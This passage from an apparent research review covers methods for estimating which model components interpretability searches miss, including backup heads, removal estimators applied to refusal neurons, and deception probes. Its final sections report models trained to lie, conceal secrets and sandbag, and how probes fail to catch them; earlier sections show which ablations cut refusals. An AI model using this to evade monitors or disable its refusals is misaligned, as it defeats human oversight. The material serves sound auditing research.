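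A low upper bound on the number of missed components doesn't limit their effect. If the search missed a single neuron that accounts for a tenth of the behavior, a random sample of 34,000 neurons from a million has a 3.4% chance of including it. To find it in a reasonable number of tests, the auditor has to patch many neurons at once.

### Why attribution patching overlooks components

Searches in large models often start with attribution patching, so its errors largely determine which important components the search leaves out. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied these errors. They count each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Nobody can patch that many individually, so a search patches only those with the highest estimates.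 This reveals which of those estimates were too high, but it misses components whose estimates were too low, because they are never patched.

Saturated attention is one cause of low estimates. An attention head scores each token and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into shares of its attention. As one token's score rises, its share follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. Suppose the score is 6, which gives the token 99.8% of the attention, and the contrasting input would lower it to −2, which gives 12%. The share would drop by 88 percentage points, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so extending its slope from there to −2 predicts a drop of only 2 points.

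Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention exactly for each patched query or key, the vectors whose match determines the attention score. They use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, in opposite directions. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero and the component appears to do nothing.

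The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has 12 layers and one of them carries the whole indirect effect. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, and dropping any other gives zero. The method divides the sum by 11 instead of 12 because dropping the component's own layer always removes its effect. The result is 0.09, close to the true value of 0.1.

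Kramár and colleagues call the corrected method AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and it found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. For neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching when averaging this way.

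### Limiting the size of a missed effect

AtP* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues added a diagnostic that limits how large a missed effect could be. It has six steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect with AtP* and rank the components.
2. Patch the top ones individually. The published examples set aside the top 1,024.
3. Choose a random subset of the remainder, including each component with a small probability p, such as 1%, and patch the whole subset at once.
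4. Repeat this for many subsets, drawing a new pair of prompts each time if the behavior covers more than one pair.
5. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of those with it. The difference, d, estimates the component's own effect.
6. Find the smallest value θ such that the data rule out an effect of θ or more for every component in the remainder.

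The last step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages that may have different spreads:

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of subsets with and without the component, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the effects in those two groups. A large t means the measured difference is well below θ. Every remaining component has to pass, so the least certain one sets the confidence of the whole result.

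If effects add up, the standard error in the denominator is about √(S/M), where S is the sum of the squared effects of the remaining components and M is the number of subsets. If each of a million neurons has an effect of 0.0001 in one direction or the other, S is 0.01, and 10,000 subsets give a standard error of 0.001. The largest difference that chance produces among a million neurons will then be about 0.005. Allowing for the error in that measurement puts the 99% limit at roughly 0.007. A missed neuron with an effect of 0.05 would be easy to detect, although 34,000 single draws would probably not have included it.

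The diagnostic relies on effects being roughly additive. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact in pairs, the bias in d is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose a neuron's true effect is 0.05, and patching it together with any one of 5,000 others has an effect 0.001 smaller than the sum of their separate effects. With p at 1%, the bias is −0.05, which cancels the neuron's effect and hides it from the diagnostic. Smaller subsets reduce the bias, and Kramár and colleagues used a p of 1% or 3% because larger values performed worse. The t-test also assumes that the subset effects are roughly normal and not skewed, which they found was usually true.

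In one example, AtP* had left a sizable effect in the remainder, and the diagnostic found it fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompts, AtP* had left no large effect, and the limit kept falling as they patched more subsets. With averaging, the diagnostic took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair of prompts. But averaging can hide a component that matters for only one prompt, for example because it responds to a single name. They found a few such components.

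### What later methods changed

Later researchers still estimate every effect and then patch the largest, but some explain the errors differently. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the whole downstream network responds to a patch, not to the function the component feeds directly. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local corrections such as those in AtP* are incomplete, but they left AtP* out of their main accuracy comparison because it divides the model into different units.

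Their own correction adds a second term to the estimate:

effect ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the second term is large compared with the first, the original estimate is unreliable. One example is head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small, which has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so an auditor who checked only the top 26 would have missed it. The second term was 1.32 times the first, well above the warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

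On IOI in Pythia-410M, the correction raised the typical error for the top heads from 22% to 47%, although splitting it into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. In the same model, the warning flagged 40% of all components and still missed 11% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Zhang and Wang note that better estimates alone don't show that a circuit is complete. As of November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still describes the accuracy of attribution patching's approximation as an open problem.

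Researchers now also use random groups to search for components. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes zeroing 256 random groups of 32 heads, then looking for up to 20 heads per type of task that would explain the results. A follow-up used 1,024 groups of eight to limit unrelated damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also avoids testing heads one by one, by assuming that only a few matter and that their effects add up. These methods can save a lot of computation, but they can't show that a list of heads is complete, because they assume that the list is short.

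### Testing the list as a whole

An auditor can test the components the search left out as a group, either by ablating every component the search found or by keeping those and ablating everything else. If a model still refuses after the auditor ablates every refusal component found, something the search missed can produce refusals. If the refusals stop, the search may still have missed components, because removing one necessary component can be enough to stop them. Keeping only the found components is the faithfulness test. If either of two components can produce the behavior without the other (an OR), a search that found only one of them still passes this test.

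Gao and Gao (2026) show in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* how hard the scores can be to interpret. Their prompts contained sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model had to label a new sentence. They scored the model by the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. In the main test, they kept a set of heads in Qwen3-4B and replaced each remaining head's output with its output on a different prompt that used the same labels.

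| Heads kept | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, rarer labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 that they had identified | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189, after a further search | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table give 59% for the rarer labels and 49% for the others. The 189 heads had more than twice the whole model's margin for both kinds of label.

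They also ablated all 189 heads on the list in an instruction-tuned version of the model. This lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00 for the two kinds of label, nearly the same as removing every head (0.60 and 1.00). An auditor who saw only this result might conclude that the list was complete, although it included just 16% of the heads.

Both tests replaced outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so they cover only the final stage of the computation. The results also depended heavily on what replaced the outputs. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, an earlier list of 67 heads lost the entire margin and did no better than a random set.

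### Components that oppose the behavior

The 189 heads could outperform the full model because many of the heads outside that set work against the correct answer. Gao and Gao call such heads brakes. Removing 24 known brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes are still part of the mechanism, because they stop the model from favoring whichever label came last, so a list that omits them is incomplete even though it scores higher.

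When some components oppose a behavior, a faithfulness score can't be read as the fraction of the mechanism found. Suppose the supporting components contribute 10 to a behavior and the opposing ones −6, for a total of 4. A search that finds supporting components worth 4 scores 100%, though it has found only 40% of the support and none of the opposition. If it then finds the rest of the support, the score rises to 250%. Finding the opposing components lowers the score back to 100%, even though the list is now more complete.

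The 60% for the 79 heads is a net figure of this kind. Replacing the unlisted heads in the first 28 layers lowered the margin, while replacing those in the last eight raised it.

An auditor can report supporting and opposing effects separately, or add up their absolute values. In the example, the absolute total is 16, so the first search found 25% of it. Both approaches assume that the effects are additive, and both require the auditor to search deliberately for opposing components. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) describes one such search, for small groups of heads whose removal improves performance. The search fixes the chosen group before the final test, to avoid picking heads whose removal helped only by chance.

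Heads that oppose a behavior can be too weak to detect individually. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads in turn, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12, so testing randomly drawn heads one at a time with a threshold of 0.15 would have found nothing. But removing the 24 strongest opposing heads together raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

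Faithfulness is also an unreliable guide to which of two lists is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) measures this with pairs of circuits of equal size. In most tasks, the better circuit is the one whose answers match the full model's more often on new prompts. In a task that asks for a later year than the one given, the better circuit is the one that gets more answers right. The table shows how often faithfulness favored the worse circuit for each replacement used for signals from outside the circuit.

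| Circuits compared | Values from another prompt | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by four automated searches, on four tasks | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Altered versions of a published circuit, later-year task | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Altered versions of the IOI circuit | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |

When measuring faithfulness with zeros led to the wrong choice of circuit in the later-year task, that circuit's accuracy was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the better one's. Using values from another prompt may have worked better partly because the researchers used the same kind of replacement to decide which circuit was better. Even so, the error rate was 18% for circuits found by automated searches.

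The proposed explanation is that replacing the outside signals gives the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive, which disrupts some circuits more than others. To test this, the researchers restored some of the original signals from outside both circuits in 100 persistent errors. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and the reversals held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough to do this. The result shows that altered inputs contribute to these errors, but it doesn't provide a corrected score, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per case and restored signals can carry information that the circuit would not compute itself.

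An auditor should therefore not drop a component from a list just because faithfulness improves without it. The component may contribute to the behavior in a way that the test conditions disrupt.

### From effect to number

Whole-list tests and random subsets measure effects, but together they can also give a minimum number of missed components. For example, if ablating everything outside the list lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and the random-subset diagnostic limits any single missed effect to 0.007, then at least 43 components are missing, assuming the effects add up. Gao and Gao use the same reasoning for their circuit. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads.

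The same tests don't set a maximum on the number of missed components. A missing effect of 0.3 could come from 43 components, from 300 that contribute 0.001 each, or from thousands that mostly cancel out. Only the single draws set a maximum, and only for components whose effect reaches the threshold when ablated alone. If 34,000 draws from a million neurons find none with an effect of 0.001 or more, at most 88 such neurons remain, at 95% confidence. If none of those 88 has an effect above 0.007, their combined effect is at most about 0.6, again assuming effects add up. Neurons below the threshold could add more, and these limits apply only to the replacement values and prompts the auditor used.

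## Backup components and repeated rounds of removal

A backup component does little until another component stops working, then takes over some of its work. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Ablating a fully dormant backup in the intact model has no effect, just like ablating a component unrelated to the behavior.

Such a backup has a catchability of zero in any search that tests components one at a time in the intact model. It adds nothing to the number of components found once or twice, to the overlap between two lists, or to the hits in a random sample of untested components. A model with no dormant backups and a model with 500 of them could therefore give identical data, and no estimator could distinguish them. More runs and larger samples don't help, so the auditor has to remove components and then search again.

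### Genes that matter only in double mutants

Geneticists have the same problem with redundant genes. If either of two genes can do a job, disabling one leaves the organism healthy, so a screen for single mutations misses both. To find them, geneticists disable both genes at once and compare the result with a prediction based on the single mutants. In yeast, they predict the double mutant's growth rate by multiplying the rates of the single mutants. If one grows at 90% of the normal rate and the other at 80%, the double mutant should grow at 72%. If it grows at only 30%, or dies, the two genes have a negative interaction. If it grows faster than predicted, they have a positive interaction. This often happens when both genes belong to one pathway, because the second mutation does little further harm once the first has broken the pathway.

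Costanzo and colleagues (2016) mapped these interactions in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. Yeast has about 6,000 genes and needs about 1,000 of them to survive under standard laboratory conditions. The researchers built more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Only about 2.4% of the double mutants showed negative interactions, so testing a few random pairs would reveal hardly any. Not all negative interactions indicate backups, since two mutations can also weaken a cell in different ways that do more harm in combination.

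Joint ablations in neural networks can also have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the individual ablations. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a community of heads in GPT-2 did far more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found the opposite in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 of the summed effect, and ablating three had 0.59, so the third feature added less than it would have alone.

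Both papers interpret their results as redundancy, but the two patterns have different consequences for a search. Suppose two components form a chain, so that the behavior needs both. Ablating either one has an effect of 1, and ablating both also has an effect of 1, which is half the sum of their separate effects. Single ablation finds both components. If instead either component is enough to produce the behavior (an OR), ablating one has an effect of 0 and ablating both has an effect of 1, so single ablation finds neither. A joint effect larger than the sum is therefore a sign of hidden backups, but a smaller one is not.

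### What the backup name movers do

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains the best-documented backups in a language model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured them again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using their own prompts, on which the logit difference averaged 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. An auditor who knew only about the 0.28 drop would credit the name movers with 11% of the behavior. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

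To check that the backups cause the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers but held the eight backups at the outputs they produce in the intact model. The model lost a further 0.57 of the logit difference.

Backups are only one source of self-repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the effect of an ablation on IOI prompts into four parts:

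remaining loss = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − change in normalization

Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the score of the correct name. They respond to the signal from the heads that copy that name, so they lower its score less when the signal weakens. Normalization contributes because the model rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, released suppression 0.32 and normalization 0.14. Large self-repair therefore doesn't always mean that a list is missing many components, since a third of the recovery in this case came from opposing heads that were already active in the intact model.

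### Searching again after removing the known components

Gong and colleagues published a method for finding backups in July 2026. Conditional co-ablation starts with a set S of components that the auditor already knows, such as the three name movers. It ablates every other component u twice, once in the intact model and once with S removed, and ranks the components by how much their effect grows:

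score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

E measures how much an ablation changes the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. If an ablation raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and E is zero. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the method needs 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 evaluations of the prompts.

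Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model can always do this job. A simple case shows why. Let the output be

y = a + b(1 − a)

where a is the main component, b is its backup and both normally equal 1. A third component, n, also equals 1 but does not appear in the formula. In the intact model y is 1. Setting b to zero leaves y at 1, and so does setting n to zero. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − a, which is zero, the same as for n. The two components have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, so any score based on those three quantities ranks them equally. Once a is removed, y equals b, and ablating b takes the output from 1 to 0 while ablating n still does nothing.

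They also prove that the change in a backup's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with the heads in S, taken individually and in every combination. When S contains three heads, there are seven interactions, one with each head, one with each pair and one with all three at once. A single comparison covers all seven, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

They tested the method by measuring how well it ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing scores 0.5.

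| Method | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect only | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, compared | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are removed. The comparison sets were the 16, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Holding the normalization constant raised the score for removing the name movers to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.

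A ranking can have a high ROC-AUC and still contain mistakes near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for GradDrop. An auditor would therefore have to check each of the top candidates individually.

Gong and colleagues next added the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between the drop in the full model's score and the drop in the circuit's score when both lose the name movers. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. The published IOI circuit scored 0.30. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal gave a lower value, 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at identifying the documented backups. A circuit can therefore reproduce the model's response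 to one ablation without containing the components that produce that response.

The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, components with higher scores tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method completed circuits better than random heads did. In five of the eight, it also beat a stricter control, the model's next strongest heads of the same type.

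The method can only find backups for components that are already in S. If the search missed both a component and its backup, the method will find neither. In the toy case of two sub-circuits joined by OR, the auditor starts without a set S, and only group ablations can reveal the redundancy.

### Are the backups really dormant?

The backup name movers already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so "dormant" is only approximately right. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the term is misleading. In their account, later components respond to the main component's signal all the time, and the apparent repair after an ablation is their ordinary response to a weaker signal, not a component switching on.

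They tested this by varying the signal instead of deleting it. On their scale λ, the main components have their normal values at 1, carry no information about the answer at 0 and point to the opposite answer at −1. A backup that switches on should stay flat as λ falls and then rise at some point. The researchers instead fit a straight line,

contribution = own part + γλ

where a negative γ means that the component contributes more as the main signal weakens. They varied two of the IOI name movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven fit the line, five of them backup name movers, and all seven had a negative γ. Two other backup heads hardly responded. The strongest response came from a negative name mover, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the values halfway between. These results come from ten heads,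 and two of the seven no longer pass if the fit leaves out the intact model.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many real backups have a low but nonzero catchability in the intact model, and a sensitive enough measurement could detect them. But an auditor will still miss a backup whose effect is below their threshold, just as they would miss a fully dormant one. Across the ten heads, γ was larger in magnitude for heads whose query weights aligned more closely with what the name movers write (rank correlation 0.82), so an auditor might use that alignment to choose which heads to test after a removal.

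Model size also affects how much of a component's importance self-repair hides. Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads in six Pythia models to remove a contribution of 0.5 from the logit difference. Self-repair made up for the whole loss in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 of the loss remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. For this task, single ablation therefore understates a component's importance less in the larger model.

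Even so, the larger model's backups are no easier to list. After a comparable ablation, one head accounted for 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, but reaching 90% in the largest model took 34 heads. The largest model's attention heads had a net recovery of only 0.07, yet preventing the selected heads from responding increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that opposing responses may partly cancel. A small visible repair may therefore come from many backups.

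### Removals that reveal no backup

For some behaviors, a second search finds no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In each of four models, they found a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness, removed it and ran the same search on what remained. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.05%.

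Removing an entire circuit may disable a backup that needs some of the same early components as the part it replaces. Punzo and colleagues therefore also removed only the 20 most important connections. The best new circuit still had a faithfulness below 0.06. The whole remaining model did no better, at 0.014 to 0.056, so nothing had taken over to any great extent. Removing other sets of 20 high-ranking connections left at least 58% of the behavior.

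The way the researchers removed connections makes a backup harder to see. They replaced each removed connection's value with its value on the contrasting sentence, which corresponds to a λ of −1. This gave the model a signal that the sentence calls for a thing, instead of only removing the information that it calls for a person, and a backup would have had to outweigh that signal. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that their search could have missed a backup that is widely distributed or that serves a different kind of sentence. Their result is good evidence against a compact backup for this task, and it shows that auditors shouldn't assume every behavior has one.

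Removing more components also does not always do more damage, because some of them may oppose the behavior, as the brakes in Gao and Gao's circuit do. Such opposition is common. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that, across 18 models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution toward it. If the first round breaks the behavior and the second removes some opposing components, the behavior could return. An auditor who removes components round by round should therefore record the behavior after every round, because damage from an earlier round may not show in the final score.

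### The removal method

Repeated removal also produces data for estimating what remains. To count the fish in a stretch of stream, ecologists close it off with nets and repeatedly catch what they can, using the same effort each time and not putting any fish back. If the catches fall quickly, few fish remain.

Suppose there are N components and each round finds the same share p of those not yet found. Writing q for 1 − p, the expected catches in three rounds are

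Np, Npq, Npq²

Each is q times the one before, and a share q³ of the components remains at the end. With two rounds, q is simply the second catch divided by the first. With three catches c₁, c₂ and c₃ that add up to T, the maximum likelihood estimate of q comes from

(q + 2q²) / (1 + q + q²) = (c₂ + 2c₃) / T

Both sides are the average number of rounds in which the search missed a component before finding it. The total is then N = T / (1 − q³).

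The method assumes that all components are equally easy to find. In the earlier example of 20 easy components with a catchability of 90% and 20 hard ones with 10%, the expected catches over three rounds are 20, 3.6 and 1.8. The catches fall rapidly because the easy components run out, so the formula gives a total of 25.8, only 0.4 more than the 25.4 found. In fact 14.6 components are still missing, nearly all of them hard to find.

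Self-repair violates another assumption of the formula, that removing one item doesn't reveal others. This holds for fish in a stream, but removing a component can make its backup detectable. Later rounds then find more components than the formula predicts, which raises the estimated total. If the last round finds as many as the first, the formula gives no finite total.

### Refusal neurons over three rounds

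In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (August 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text, for neurons that contribute to refusing harmful text requests. Each search had three rounds. After a round, the researchers held the neurons they had confirmed at values typical of safe requests, then searched again. They found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, at most about 0.01% of its neurons. The first round found only 38% to 78% of those identified across all three rounds.

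The last three columns below are new calculations that apply the removal formula to the counts from Li and colleagues, who did not estimate how many neurons remained.

| Model | Found in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Counts the formula predicts | Estimated missing | Estimated fraction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 76, 23, 7 | 3 | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 34, 11, 4 | 2 | 97% |
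| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | 55, 25, 11 | 9 | 91% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | 42, 23, 12 | 14 | 84% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 59, 39, 25 | 47 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 71, 22, 7 | 3 (poor fit) | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | 45, 19, 8 | 6 (poor fit) | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | 56, 19, 7 | 4 (poor fit) | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 56, 42, 31 | 92 (poor fit) | 58% |
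| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | 34, 12, 4 | No usable estimate | – |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average on the right-hand side of the formula is (22 + 14)/105 = 0.343. This gives a q of 0.298, so each round found about 70% of what was left. The share still missing is 0.298³, or 2.6%, and the total is about 108.

For Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the second round found more neurons than the first. The formula assumes constant catchability and can accommodate this only with a low value, about 25% per round, which leaves about 92 neurons unfound. The standard error is about 54, so this estimate would be rough even if the formula fit well. The counts for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking fell from 40 to 1 and then rose to 10, which no constant catchability can explain. A chi-squared test rejects the formula at the 5% level for five of the ten models, including these two.

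Li and colleagues interpret the neurons found in the second and third rounds as backups that became active after earlier removals. They may be right, but some of these neurons may have been detectable from the start. About 2,000 neurons per model passed an initial statistical screen, but each round tested only the 500 highest-ranked for a causal effect. When a round removed confirmed neurons from the pool, others moved up into the top 500, and the next round tested them for the first time. Repeating the three rounds without holding the confirmed neurons at their safe values would show how many of the later finds depend on backups becoming active.

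### Most neurons found, most refusals unexplained

The formula fits Qwen3-VL-8B almost perfectly. It estimates a total of about 101 neurons, with a standard error of about 6, and the 92 neurons found are 91% of that total. But when Li and colleagues ablated all 92, the model still refused 87.2% of direct harmful requests, down from 98.3%. An auditor relying on the estimate alone might have concluded that the search had found nearly the whole refusal mechanism.

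The nine or so neurons that the search is estimated to have missed are unlikely to account for the rest. If they had the same average effect as the other 92, ablating them too would lower refusal by about one more percentage point. Most of the mechanism must be in parts of the model that this search can't find, and the removal estimate doesn't include those parts.

The search tested neurons one at a time, so it could not detect two neurons that each compensate for the other. Further rounds would not have helped, because the search never removed either neuron. It also scored each neuron by its effect on the probability that the answer begins like a standard refusal. A neuron can change that probability by changing the wording while the model still refuses. On a separate set of harmful questions, ablating the 92 neurons lowered the rate of standard refusal phrases by 18 percentage points, but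 the rate of refusals, as classified by a judge model, fell by only 7.5 points.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the estimated fraction of neurons found was slightly higher, at 97%, and ablating the 48 listed neurons lowered refusal from 93% to 6%. Two searches can therefore find nearly the same estimated fraction of neurons but miss very different amounts of the effect.

Li and colleagues' search for neurons that respond to harmful images is a more extreme case. They paired the images with a neutral question, so that only the image was harmful. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the time, but none of the three rounds found any neurons. No estimator can work from three counts of zero, and it would be clearly wrong to read them as saturation. Li and colleagues conclude that the response to images is spread over many neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect.

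### One refusal direction or several

Researchers also disagree about how many parts refusal has when they count directions in activation space instead of neurons. Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and concluded that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently. They also found cones, which are continuous ranges of directions that all influence it.

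Li and colleagues' 2026 results are closer to the second view. They removed increasing numbers of directions that separate harmful from safe requests, each time at a single layer, and concluded that text refusal is concentrated in about five directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7. Removing 100 random directions lowered it by 3. The effect levels off while still very small, which shows that further directions chosen in the same way add little but doesn't show that five directions account for most of the behavior.

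The other models differ. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, five directions lowered refusal by 48 points and fifty lowered it by 52, which fits the idea of a small number of directions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect grew from 2 points with five directions to 7 with fifty, so it had not leveled off at five.

The two sides of the dispute are partly answering different questions. Arditi and colleagues asked whether changing one direction is enough to change the behavior, and Wollschläger and colleagues asked how many directions can do so. Both answers can be correct for the same model, because changing any one of several directions may be enough. Neither count of directions can be compared directly with a count of neurons, because many neurons can write to the same direction and one neuron can contribute to several. An auditor who reports that refusal has one direction and 92 neurons has counted two kinds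 of component, and needs a separate estimate of what is missing for each.

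## Components that act only on inputs the search did not use

A search samples prompts as well as components. If an SAE feature is inactive on every prompt in a search, zeroing it has no measured effect. Attribution patching also gives it a score of zero, because its activation is the same on each prompt and its contrast. The feature may still drive deception on other kinds of prompts, but repeating the search with the same prompts won't find it.

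Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over prompts can also hide a component that acts on only a few of them. Suppose that ablating a feature halves the behavior on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.5%, so a search with a 1% threshold misses it. Scoring that kind of prompt separately would have ranked the feature near the top.

### Different kinds of deception

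*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that only a few of the 64 attention heads in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed much to lying, on average over 50 prompts. But a model can lie because a prompt tells it to, conceal a fact because it has an incentive to, or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). If these forms of deception use different components, a search based on one of them will miss components behind the others.

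Most of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, here to separate deceptive answers from honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on prompted lying also work on models trained to lie. In the prompted test, system prompts led models to give false answers to trivia questions they otherwise answered correctly. For the trained test, the researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. For example, some concealed a belief about the user's gender, and others underperformed on mathematics questions in English. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise.

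The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on statements made under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

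The researchers trained new detectors for each model, so the drop isn't just the result of applying an old probe to new weights. Part of the drop comes from where they set the threshold, since the first probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. They also gave a model the gender secret in its system prompt instead of training it in. The first and third detectors were still near chance, so they detected this kind of lie poorly whether the secret was trained in or prompted. The second scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

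*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a smaller difference between instructed and uninstructed lying in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others gave it only an incentive. Probes trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.89 on uninstructed deception, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on uninstructed deception itself. But when the probes trained on instructed deception also had to identify the type of deception, they correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions.

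Sandbagging seems to be harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on generic instructions to be honest or deceptive and tested it on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Its AUC ranged from 0.37 to 0.98 and was 0.52 on sandbagging. The best of their more specific probes reached 0.66 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did differ between honest and deceptive answers, although some of that difference may be peculiar to each dataset. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a probe trained on instructed dishonesty gave high scores to one sandbagging model, but it scored another no higher during sandbagging than when that model had the password that restored its performance.

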